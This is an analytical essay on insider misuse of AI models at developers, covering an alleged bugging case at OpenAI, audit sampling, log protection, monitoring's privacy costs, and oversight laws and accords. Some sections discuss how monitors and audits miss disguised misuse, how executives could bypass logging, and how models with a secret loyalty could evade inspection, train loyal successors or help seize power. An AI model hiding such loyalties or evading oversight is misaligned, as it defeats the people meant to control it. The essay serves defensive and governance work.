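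### The recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026 American prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations at the company's San Francisco offices. He entered no plea at his first hearing, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug in the company's San Francisco headquarters* (2026). The case has not gone to trial, and the account below consists of allegations by prosecutors and OpenAI.

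Alfozan, a Saudi national, joined OpenAI in July 2025. The complaint alleges that he asked an internal AI productivity tool about the company's buildings, the capacity of its meeting rooms, and where its leaders and outside partners met. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), citing the BBC, dates these questions between 17 August and 16 September. According to an FBI affidavit described in Gioino's *FBI says an OpenAI engineer used his wife's AI chatbot* (2026), office cameras recorded him on ten days in September near a conference room that only executives and their assistants could reserve.

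Between 24 and 30 September, someone used a chatbot account linked to Alfozan's wife to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder, add live listening and encrypt the memory card. The account shared technical identifiers with Alfozan's own account. The complaint does not charge his wife.

OpenAI believes someone installed the device on about 28 September. The conference room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere showed Alfozan nearby for about four hours that afternoon. On 30 September OpenAI staff found the device, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The company copied the memory card but could not recover or decrypt any of the files.

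On 5 October a camera in the room recorded Alfozan apparently checking behind the television. Security staff also opened a bag he had left in a printer room and found his wallet, his identity card and a second, similar device. FBI agents arrested him on 9 October. Prosecutors say he had planned to fly one-way to Riyadh with his wife and son three days later.

A judge ordered him held without bail later that month as a flight risk, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). In November prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer. These included dozens of recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI "throughout September 2026", according to a CNBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi National Charged In OpenAI Bugging To Be Released* (2026). Prosecutors also alleged that he had photographed confidential files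 and uploaded files to Dropbox, according to Moon's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (2026).

On 24 November the same judge, Alex Tse, ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond. Alfozan must wear an ankle monitor and stay in Northern California, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," Tse said, as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026). Alfozan is charged only with intercepting conversations. The defence says prosecutors have admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or working for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors reply that their investigation continues.

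### What found the device and what explained it afterwards

Staff found the device behind the television, and it is unclear what made them look there. The September footage, the questions to the internal tool and the chatbot prompts helped to explain the device, but nothing made public so far suggests that any of them led staff to it.

In a statement printed in full in Information Age's *OpenAI worker arrested after recording device found in office* (2026), OpenAI credits its models with helping to "understand the device and where it had come from" and to identify the employee. It calls the case an example of how AI can help against sophisticated threats. By its account, though, the models sped up an investigation that had already begun. Gioino asked OpenAI whether anything had alerted it to the questions before the discovery, and had received no reply when the article was published.

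The first of those questions came about six weeks before staff found the device. They would have been hard for a monitor to pick out, because an assistant arranging a meeting asks the same things. A narrower rule might flag an engineer who keeps asking about rooms he isn't allowed to book, though even this would produce many false alarms.

The November allegations suggest a bigger failure, because a device installed on 28 September cannot have recorded meetings earlier that month. If prosecutors are right about the dates, someone had been recording conversations at OpenAI for weeks by other means, apparently without anyone noticing.

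The conference room camera worked much better than the general surveillance. It covered one known hiding place that hardly anyone had a reason to check, so it produced useful evidence within days and few false alarms. Close monitoring is much easier to justify and staff once there is a specific lead.

### The arithmetic of sampling

Few companies can afford to have people read every session, so auditors usually read a sample. Suppose they read 5 per cent of sessions, chosen at random, and recognise half the misuse they read. The chance of catching a single act is 2.5 per cent (0.05 × 0.5). An employee who misuses the model 20 times has about a 40 per cent chance of being caught (1 − 0.975²⁰). After 100 acts, the chance is about 92 per cent.

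Random audits therefore work best against repeated misuse. An engineer who looks up a former girlfriend every day will probably be caught within a year. But someone who needs only one answer about a pathogen has a 97.5 per cent chance of escaping the audit. Even an auditor who read every query and recognised all misuse would discover this one only after it had been answered. Fear of punishment won't stop the person asking if he expects to be abroad before the audit finds him.

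The figure for 100 acts is also too optimistic, because it assumes that an auditor who misses one act is just as likely to recognise the next. A person who disguises one request well will probably disguise the rest. Suppose auditors always recognise misuse by half of the misusers and never by the other half. They still recognise half of all misuse on average, but the chance of catching a given misuser after 100 acts falls from 92 per cent to just under 50, and further acts can't raise it above 50. More sampling won't catch the well-disguised half, so the company needs auditors who understand the subject, or other evidence such as a colleague's concern.

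Auditing a few dangerous sessions thoroughly is a better use of time than auditing everything lightly. Suppose 3,000 staff run 20 sessions a day each. Reading 5 per cent of them at five minutes a session would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 full-time auditors. If 60 people with helpful-only access run 200 sessions a day between them, reading every one would take about 33 hours, or four auditors, even at ten minutes a session. Assuming an auditor recognises misuse half the time when reading a session that contains it, reading every session would catch a single act half the time, compared with one time in 40 when reading 5 per cent. If auditors read each session before the model's answer reached the user, they could also prevent the harm, but the user would have to wait.

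### Police officers and company staff who looked people up

Police forces, intelligence agencies and technology companies have long given staff access to databases about other people, and some staff have used them for private reasons. Most of these systems kept logs, but organisations differed in how soon anyone read them and why.

In a 2013 letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the inspector general of the US National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, described 12 cases of deliberate misuse since 2003. In one, a man searched for six email addresses belonging to a former girlfriend on his first day with access. A review of the audit records exposed him four days later. Another employee listened to the phone calls of foreign women without a valid reason between 1998 and 2003. The agency became aware of him because a woman he was seeing told a colleague she suspected he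 was listening to her calls.

In 2011, Anne Rasmusson, a former police officer in Minnesota, asked the state who had looked at her driving-licence record. The log showed that 104 officers from 18 agencies had opened it 425 times. Every lookup had been recorded, but nobody counted them until she asked. Several local governments later paid to settle her claims.

Such misuse is not rare. In 2016, Sadie Gurman and Eric Tucker of the Associated Press asked police agencies across the United States for their disciplinary records. They counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which someone resigned, or was suspended or dismissed, over misusing a database, and more than 250 others that led to milder discipline. The agencies' records were incomplete and covered only misuse that had been discovered.

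Asking users to state a reason is a limited safeguard because they can lie. The Wichita Eagle reported in 2024 that the police chief of Sedgwick, a small town in Kansas, had used licence-plate cameras to look for a former girlfriend's car 164 times in about four months. He gave false reasons for the searches. To catch him, an auditor would have had to check those reasons against real cases, or simply notice how often he searched for the same car.

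Technology companies have had similar trouble. According to Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang's book *An Ugly Truth* (2021), Facebook dismissed 52 employees between January 2014 and August 2015 for misusing their access to users' data. In the Twitter case, the US Department of Justice brought charges more than four years after the lookups began, so a company may need its logs years after the event. Much of that delay was the criminal investigation, which makes it a poor measure of how long Twitter took to notice.

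These cases come from organisations that eventually found the misuse, so typical delays may be longer. Still, they suggest two inexpensive measures for a deployer whose AI assistant can open customer or police records. The deployer can check automatically for repeated searches about one person and searches about people connected with the employee. It can also let people see who has viewed their records, as Estonia does for many of its state databases. A victim is far more likely than an auditor to recognise the name of a former partner. For this to work, the log has to list every person whose records the assistant opened, because an employee can ask for a summary of someone's life without opening any files himself.

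### The proposal for internal audit at AI developers

Reading logged sessions can reveal what employees did, but someone also has to check that the logs are complete and that reviewers act on them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving this job to an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Banks, listed companies and public bodies commonly have such teams to provide assurance, meaning evidence-backed statements about whether an organisation's controls work.

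The proposal divides audits into three levels:

- Model-level audits test the model itself, for example whether it has dangerous abilities and whether its filters reliably block harmful answers. They cost the most and go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round the filters.
- System-level audits test what surrounds the model, including access controls, logging, monitoring and the response to incidents. Auditors can use many of the skills they already have from other industries, and the results last longer.
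- Governance-level audits examine who can approve a release or override a control, and how concerns reach senior leaders. They are the cheapest and disrupt development least.

System-level audits are the most useful against insider misuse. For instance, on every platform where staff or contractors use a model, an auditor could send a harmless test request that the filters should catch. If a request never reached a reviewer, the auditor would know that the filters or the review process had failed on that platform. This test would probably have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms much sooner.

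Gomez and colleagues compare auditing by an in-house team, by an outside firm, and by a mixture in which a chief audit executive inside the company brings in specialists. An outside firm looks more independent than staff auditors, but it is harder to trust with secrets and gives more people access to sensitive material. The mixture lets the company keep the most sensitive work in-house while outsiders check the rest, and Gomez and colleagues consider it more flexible.

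They also recommend auditing different subjects at different intervals. They cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit's findings could be three releases out of date. A company might reasonably review its board procedures once a year but test its logging every day.

Auditors need technical evidence such as logs and code to reach firm conclusions, but each person who sees that evidence could leak it. Organisations can limit this risk with measures such as tiered access, a controlled "clean room" for examining material, and caps on how much an auditor can see and for how long. A company would place the same kinds of limits on its engineers.

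The proposal fills a gap. Developers already pay outside organisations such as METR to test their models, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone provides similar assurance about the companies' own controls. The EU's Code of Practice asks signatories to make someone responsible for this assurance and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but it does not specify who should do the work. The proposal sets out design choices without testing them at an AI company. Jonas Schuett, who had earlier argued for internal audit at AI developers, warned that auditors may find it hard to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

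In 2008 the French bank Société Générale lost €4.9 billion on unauthorised positions taken by one trader, Jérôme Kerviel. The bank's controls had produced more than 70 alerts about his trades, but staff had generally accepted his explanations. Internal auditors should therefore review a sample of closed alerts and check whether the person who closed each one verified the explanation before accepting it.

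### Who reads the logs, and who watches the readers

At most companies, a security team would read the logs. Its members are insiders with unusually broad access, since they can see what every colleague asked and what a helpful-only model answered. One of them could use the logs to spy on an acquaintance, collect dangerous answers without asking the model for them, or delete evidence of a friend's misuse.

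The people whose actions the log records should not be able to change it. One safeguard is to include in each new entry a short code calculated from the entry before it. If someone alters an old entry, its code no longer matches the one stored in the next entry, so they have to recalculate every later code to hide the change. The company can also send the latest code every evening to an outside body, where the insider cannot change it. This protects entries already in the log but does not reveal activity that nobody recorded.

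Log readers also need limits on what they see. The system can restrict them to sessions selected by a rule or at random, and hide the employee's name until they open a case and record a reason. Browsing a particular colleague's history should require a second person's approval.

A separate log should record searches by the people who read the logs, and someone outside the security team should review it. An alert on searches for one's own name might have exposed the FBI spy Robert Hanssen years earlier. An AI company could set similar alerts for employees who look up their own security files, or for log readers who repeatedly open one colleague's sessions.

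The internal auditors can check the security team's searches, and the security team can check the auditors' access, so the company does not need an endless chain of reviewers. Hiding misuse would then take someone from each team. The company can test both teams with planted examples of misuse, as it would test the people who approve changes.

### What monitoring costs in privacy and trust

An AI monitor can read every session, which no human team could do. In one respect this is less intrusive than random audits, because human reviewers see only the sessions it flags. But the monitor's reach also makes abuse easier. Employees ask AI assistants about illnesses, pay disputes and difficult managers. With only a change in its instructions, a monitor that finds sessions about malware could find employees who are thinking of joining a union or complaining to a regulator.

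A 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues, covering 94 samples and more than 23,000 workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but found that it increased stress. Workers had better attitudes where the monitoring was more open and less invasive. Another meta-analysis that year, by Rudolf Siegel and two co-authors, found a slight link between monitoring and counterproductive behaviour such as breaking rules. This may be partly because employers monitor more where they already have problems. Both reviews mainly concern systems that track how people work, so they cannot show whether monitoring for security prevents misuse, but they do suggest that it will reduce staff's goodwill towards the company.

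Distrust also weakens security directly. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that reportedly involved their private messages, and employees at any AI company may now wonder whether security monitoring is also used to find critics. If they do, some will move their conversations to private accounts, where the company can't monitor them. Others may stop reporting concerns, and monitoring would not make up for the lost reports, since colleagues can notice things that never appear in a log.

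A company can limit the damage by giving staff a list of what the monitor looks for, without revealing the exact rules that would help someone evade it. It can forbid managers to use the results for performance reviews, and require approval from outside the security team before anyone adds a new kind of search. Internal auditors can then compare the monitor's actual instructions with the list. European employers also have legal reasons to be open about monitoring. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania's courts had failed to protect an employee whose employer read his private messages on a work account. Among other things, those courts had not established whether the employer had warned him beforehand about the extent of the monitoring.

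Monitoring should be heaviest where access is most dangerous. Engineers who use a helpful-only model can reasonably expect someone to read every session, and can do personal tasks elsewhere. For everyone else, automatic checks and human review of a small random sample of sessions are easier to defend than reading everything.

An AI developer that runs a public chatbot may hold the private conversations of its employees and their families, and so has an additional temptation to search those conversations. The prompts from the account linked to Alfozan's wife became important evidence, although the complaint does not identify the chatbot. A developer should not search such accounts to monitor its staff. If it has grounds to suspect a crime, it can go to the police, who can ask a court for access to a particular account.

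## Insiders who run the organisation, and oversight from outside

A chief executive who wants to misuse his company's model can change the controls on it, so he may not have to get round them. He can tell the head of security to exempt his account from logging. If his requests need a second person's approval, he can appoint an approver who owes him a promotion. He can also dismiss an engineer who objects and give some other reason.

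Executives routinely grant exceptions and hire and dismiss people, usually for good reasons, so a leader who does these things to bypass a control need not look suspicious. The records would show an authorised person making an authorised change. A control restrains a leader only if someone the leader cannot overrule finds out when it is bypassed and has the power to act. Two well-documented abuse cases show how an organisation can seem to have such people and still protect the abuser.

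### Larry Nassar's protectors

Larry Nassar was the doctor for the US women's gymnastics team and also saw patients at Michigan State University. He sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women, often under the pretence of medical treatment. He didn't run either organisation, but their leaders could decide who investigated him and who heard about the complaints.

A patient complained to the university about Nassar in 2014. Its investigator cleared him after relying on medical specialists who worked at the university and knew him. Nassar's dean, William Strampel, told him to have another person in the room during sensitive procedures but never made sure that he did, and Nassar went on abusing patients. In 2019 a jury convicted Strampel of wilful neglect of duty, among other charges.

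In the summer of 2015 USA Gymnastics, the sport's governing body, learned that elite gymnasts had complained too. Its president, Steve Penny, told the FBI and two senior officials at the US Olympic Committee. Ropes & Gray, a law firm the committee later hired to investigate, reported in 2018 that neither official had told the committee's board or done anything to protect athletes. Both had deleted an email that named Nassar. USA Gymnastics gave false reasons, such as illness, for his absence from events and let him retire quietly. Nobody warned the university, where he kept seeing patients until a former gymnast went to the police and a newspaper in August 2016.

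The FBI was an outside body with ample legal powers, but it did little better. The Justice Department's inspector general found in 2021 that the bureau's Indianapolis office had interviewed one athlete by telephone, then did little about the case for months. During that time, the head of the office talked to Penny about getting a job at the Olympic Committee. According to civil court documents cited by the inspector general, Nassar abused about 70 or more athletes after the FBI first heard of him. The job discussions may not have caused the delay, but investigators who hope to work in an industry have a conflict of interest when they investigate it.

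### Theodore McCarrick and the bishops who vouched for him

Theodore McCarrick ran his organisation, first as Catholic archbishop of Newark and then of Washington. He had a reputation for sharing a bed with seminarians, students for the priesthood whose ordination depended on him. In 2020 the Vatican published a long account of how he had kept being promoted.

In 1999 the archbishop of New York, Cardinal John O'Connor, set out the allegations against McCarrick in a letter that reached Pope John Paul II. The Pope's ambassador then asked four New Jersey bishops what they knew. Some of them had worked under McCarrick, and the Vatican later concluded that three of the four gave inaccurate and incomplete information. McCarrick wrote to the Pope's secretary denying that he had ever had sexual relations with anyone. John Paul believed him and appointed him to Washington in 2000.

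After further complaints, Vatican officials asked McCarrick in 2006 and 2008 to keep a low profile. They held no formal inquiry and imposed no penalty, and he continued to travel and appear in public. The Church removed him from the priesthood in 2019, but only after a man reported in 2017 that McCarrick had abused him as a boy in the 1970s. No criminal court convicted McCarrick before he died in 2025, because a judge had found him unfit to stand trial.

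McCarrick's superior could have dismissed him at any time, but relied on what McCarrick and his colleagues chose to report. The directors of an AI company are in the same position if everything they know about their chief executive's use of its models comes from him and his staff. They need their own access to the logs, and reviewers whose careers don't depend on him.

### How AI could replace a leader's accomplices

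McCarrick and Nassar needed other people to keep quiet, but leaders who want to seize power have so far needed people's active help, which those people can refuse. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly, and lawmakers got in and voted the decree down within hours. The Constitutional Court later gave part of the credit to ordinary citizens and to the reluctance of the soldiers and police.

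Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, writing in 2025 for the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could remove this obstacle. Their reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. Seizing power has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, officials and engineers, and their refusal can stop it.
2. AI systems that do these people's work as well as they do could replace them.
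3. A developer can build an AI system to obey one person, which is much harder to achieve with a human workforce.
4. A few people at AI companies and in governments will control the most capable systems.
5. A very small group, or even one person, could therefore seize power, including in an established democracy.

A plot that needs fewer accomplices is less likely to be exposed, because each accomplice might talk. Suppose a plot needs 200 people, each with a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is about 98 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). If AI reduces the number to five, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Real conspirators influence one another, so the 98 per cent figure is probably too high, but the difference would still be large.

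A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him. The leaders of an AI company could keep its strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, persuasion, weapons design or political strategy, gradually gaining power until nobody could stop them. Such leaders would want a perfectly obedient model, and neither plan requires the model to malfunction.

### Models with a secret loyalty

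Davidson and his co-authors also describe models with a secret loyalty. Such a model behaves normally in tests and works well for its customers, but advances one person's interests when it can. An army might buy it to run autonomous weapons, which would pass every security check and then follow that person's orders during a coup.

A chief executive might once have needed a team of engineers to train such a model, and any of them could have exposed him. If AI systems do most of the research, he could use those systems instead. The loyal model could then help to train its successors to have the same loyalty, even if no human at the company knew about it.

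Users caught Grok's instruction to ignore criticism of Elon Musk because they could read it, but they would not be able to see a loyalty trained into the model's weights. Inspectors might miss it too, because hidden behaviour is hard to detect in large models. An employee who plants such a loyalty has to hope that they do, whereas a chief executive can also choose who inspects the model.

### The proposed safeguards, and the objections

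Davidson and his co-authors want developers to adopt and enforce rules against this kind of misuse that also apply to their own leaders. Models would refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and auditors would examine them for secret loyalties. Developers would also share their most capable systems with several other parties, so that no small group had sole access. Governments would set principles for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make it less likely that models with the same secret loyalty controlled all those systems at once.

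Scepticism about the most dramatic scenario is fair, because it needs capable robots or control of existing weapons, and a chatbot can't physically guard a building. But a leader only has to replace enough of the people who would refuse, and the analysts, programmers and administrators among them do work that AI can take over without robots. Safeguards take years to establish, and a leader who already has AI that can do this work has little reason to accept them.

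Rivals are another source of reassurance. If several companies and countries have similar models, one leader's plot will meet opponents who are just as well equipped. The larger the gap between them, the less reassuring this is. A one-month lead probably wouldn't be enough for a plot to succeed, but a company whose AI speeds up its own research might extend its lead to a year or more. The proposal to share access is meant to prevent such a gap.

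Sharing also creates risk, since every additional organisation with a powerful model has insiders who might misuse it. More people could then get help with a pathogen, even if no single person could dominate the rest. Developers can reduce the conflict between preventing domination and preventing this kind of misuse by sharing selectively. For example, a model could help a legislature's security staff defend their networks but still refuse questions about biological viruses.

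A model can refuse to help with a coup and still let engineers shut it down or retrain it. This matters because some people worry about models that disobey their developers, who may need to correct a faulty one. A harder problem is that retraining could also remove the refusal, so somebody outside the chief executive's control has to approve changes to the model.

The most practical objection is that the safeguards need the consent of the people they would restrain. Davidson and his co-authors answer that nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power. A chief executive who might lose the race has a reason to support rules that would also bind the winner. This argument gets weaker as one company or government pulls ahead, which is a reason to settle the rules early. The rules would be useful even if nobody attempts a coup, because the same refusals and audits would hinder an executive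 looking for compromising material on a critic.

### Directors, auditors, inspectors and regulators

An independent director can question a chief executive and vote to remove him. An outside auditor can test whether the controls work, but usually depends on the company to act on the findings. Regulators can demand information, send inspectors to the premises to ask for records, and impose penalties. An internal audit team can do much of the daily checking, provided the chief executive can't dismiss its head and the team reports to the directors.

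A board's formal power over a chief executive can be weak in practice. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats. A law firm's review later concluded that his conduct had not required his removal, and nobody had accused him of misusing a model. But a future board with much stronger grounds could face the same pressure, particularly if it could not explain its reasons publicly. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, so he could remove directors who displease him.

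Directors would be better able to act if the company had already set rules for what happens when a leader refuses oversight. For instance, if anyone switched off logging for an executive's account, the system could automatically alert the independent directors and an outside auditor. The directors would not have to discover the missing logs themselves, and the auditor would know whether the directors had acted.

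Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May that let US officials test their powerful models. Officials can learn from such tests what an insider could do with a model, but not who at the company can use it without filters.

### What the law requires on internal use

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from using their models internally, and how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by "internal or external parties". Developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal-use risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. They must report serious safety incidents within 15 days,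 or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has substantially identical text on internal use, according to Delaney and colleagues. They point out that neither law sets a minimum standard for a developer's plan. A developer has to describe what it does and then do it, so one with weak insider controls can comply by describing them accurately.

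The two laws also focus on catastrophes. An executive reading a journalist's messages falls far below SB 53's threshold for deaths or damage, and a bloodless seizure of power might not meet it either.

The EU's Code of Practice is more explicit about insiders, and commits signatories to guard against them, including models that copy themselves out or carry out sabotage. Signatories must also describe to the European AI Office all their security measures and how they have used the model, including any use in developing or overseeing other models. Developers can decline to sign, but must then show another way of complying with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues note that the act does not specify whether it covers internal use, so a company that hasn't signed could dispute that the duty applies there.

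### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Its commitments have four layers, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises:

- Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
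- An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same things.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

None of the four layers mentions employees or executives who misuse a model. The first concerns what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and the other three are checks on the first. A company could satisfy all four while its chief executive used a helpful-only model without any logging, because the model would be doing what its user wanted.

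The structure would still work against insider misuse if the companies widened its scope. The auditors report directly to the board committee, so bad news doesn't have to pass through the chief executive. Companies could have the auditors also test the controls on staff access, and have the committee approve any exemption for a senior executive.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The companies have now agreed to hire their outside auditors by 31 December, with January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Those control standards are an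 obvious place to address misuse by insiders.

### What makes oversight effective

Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes and found that authorities and industry bodies had created them because they believed market forces would not produce enough protection. The regimes change companies' incentives. The researchers think they work better when the burden matches the risk and the companies have had a say in the rules.

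Mitch and colleagues then sketched four approaches for AI developers and judged how much security each would achieve.

| Approach | Who takes part | What a developer can lose | Expected security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | All developers of high-risk models | Money, through rising penalties, or permission to operate | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that want government business | Its authorisation | Medium |
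| Industry certification | Developers that volunteer | Its certificate and some reputation | Medium to low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Developers that choose to | Nothing formal | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about regimes that do not exist yet, and the strictest approach also costs companies the most. The accord is closest to self-regulation. It has outside auditors, as the stronger approaches do, but a company that ignores its auditor loses only goodwill. SB 53 has a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing.

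Government-enforced standards would include in-person inspections, attacks staged by government testers, quarterly risk reports and protection for whistleblowers. Inspections would be especially useful for catching misuse by leaders, because a written report could omit the chief executive's account and its reader would have no way to tell. An inspector could ask for a list of every account exempt from logging and who approved each exemption, then check the list against the system.

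Penalties also have to apply to the person responsible, because an executive who misuses a model for his own purposes may not mind much if the company pays a fine. He would care more about losing his access, his position or his right to run such a company, and a regulator could seek those penalties if the law allowed it.

Making a government the sole overseer can be a mistake, because its own leaders might also misuse AI. An agency that can inspect every developer and take control of their models would be valuable to a president planning to stay in office illegally. Dividing the work helps; for example, one agency could inspect developers, a legislative committee could receive its findings, and a court could rule on any order to hand over a model.

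### The evidence a regulator could ask for

An inspector or regulator needs to know what to look for. Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers make a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe, and that they make a separate one for insiders. It doesn't have to show zero risk. It has to show that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond what people can already do with public models and other tools. They sort the evidence on insiders by means, motive and opportunity:

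- On means, developers would report controlled experiments on whether the internal model gives more help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons than public ones do. They would add scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, and the results of attempts to get round the model's refusals.
- On motive, they would report on vetting, breaches of security rules and worrying behaviour, with the number of people flagged where privacy law allows.
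- On opportunity, they would give the rules for access and the approximate number of people at each level, including those who can retrain a model, reach its weights or use it with reduced filters. They would also describe logging, searches for unusual use, limits on the volume of requests, approval rules, training against coercion, and past security incidents.

The evidence on opportunity also includes staged attacks in which the tester plays an insider backed by a foreign intelligence service. The results of these attacks deserve more weight than the descriptions of controls, because an accurately described control can still fail.

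Developers would focus on their riskiest internal system and update the report every three months. If a new model or an unforeseen incident largely invalidated the safety case, they would have 14 days to replace it. In each report, they would present the strongest arguments against their own conclusions. They would also explain why they left out any evidence, so that a regulator could tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

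The list covers ordinary staff in detail but includes little about their bosses. A regulator could also ask who can exempt an executive from a control, whether anyone has done so in the past three months, and whether the head of security or of internal audit can take a concern to the directors without the chief executive's permission.

### Should the public see it?

Delaney and colleagues advise developers to file the insider evidence with regulators in a confidential annex, so that it doesn't help an insider avoid detection, and to publish more about how they guard against misbehaving models. Companies seldom publish the results of staged attacks on their own systems, also to avoid helping insiders escape detection.

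The advice is sound for details such as what triggers an alert, but people outside the company bear much of the harm from misuse, and they can't judge a risk they never hear about. Secrecy can also hide a regulator's failures. Delaney and colleagues say the value of reporting depends on whether regulators can assess what they receive. If the annex is confidential and nobody in the agency understands it, the public will not find out until something goes wrong. Nassar's victims would have been safer if more people had known that the FBI had a complaint about him.

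Confidentiality can spread beyond what security requires. In August 2026 the US government and leading AI companies agreed on a voluntary framework for officials to review the most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it, which annoyed smaller developers. Without access to the framework, the public can't tell whether it covers insiders or whether a company has followed it.

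A better rule is to decide what to publish by asking whom each piece of evidence would help. Employees can often guess roughly how many colleagues use a helpful-only model, so publishing the number would help a malicious insider much less than it would help everyone else. The same goes for whether the company logs all internal use, whether executives are subject to the same controls, when an outsider last tested those controls, and how many cases of misuse the company confirmed that year. Alert rules, personal files and unrepaired weaknesses belong in the annex. The company could publish an account of each weakness after fixing it.

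A confidential annex gives no protection against a chief executive, because his own staff write it and he can read it. Keeping it from the public hides the controls only from people with less power than he has. The case for publication is therefore strongest for the evidence about leaders, and an outside auditor should sign that evidence, rather than the company.
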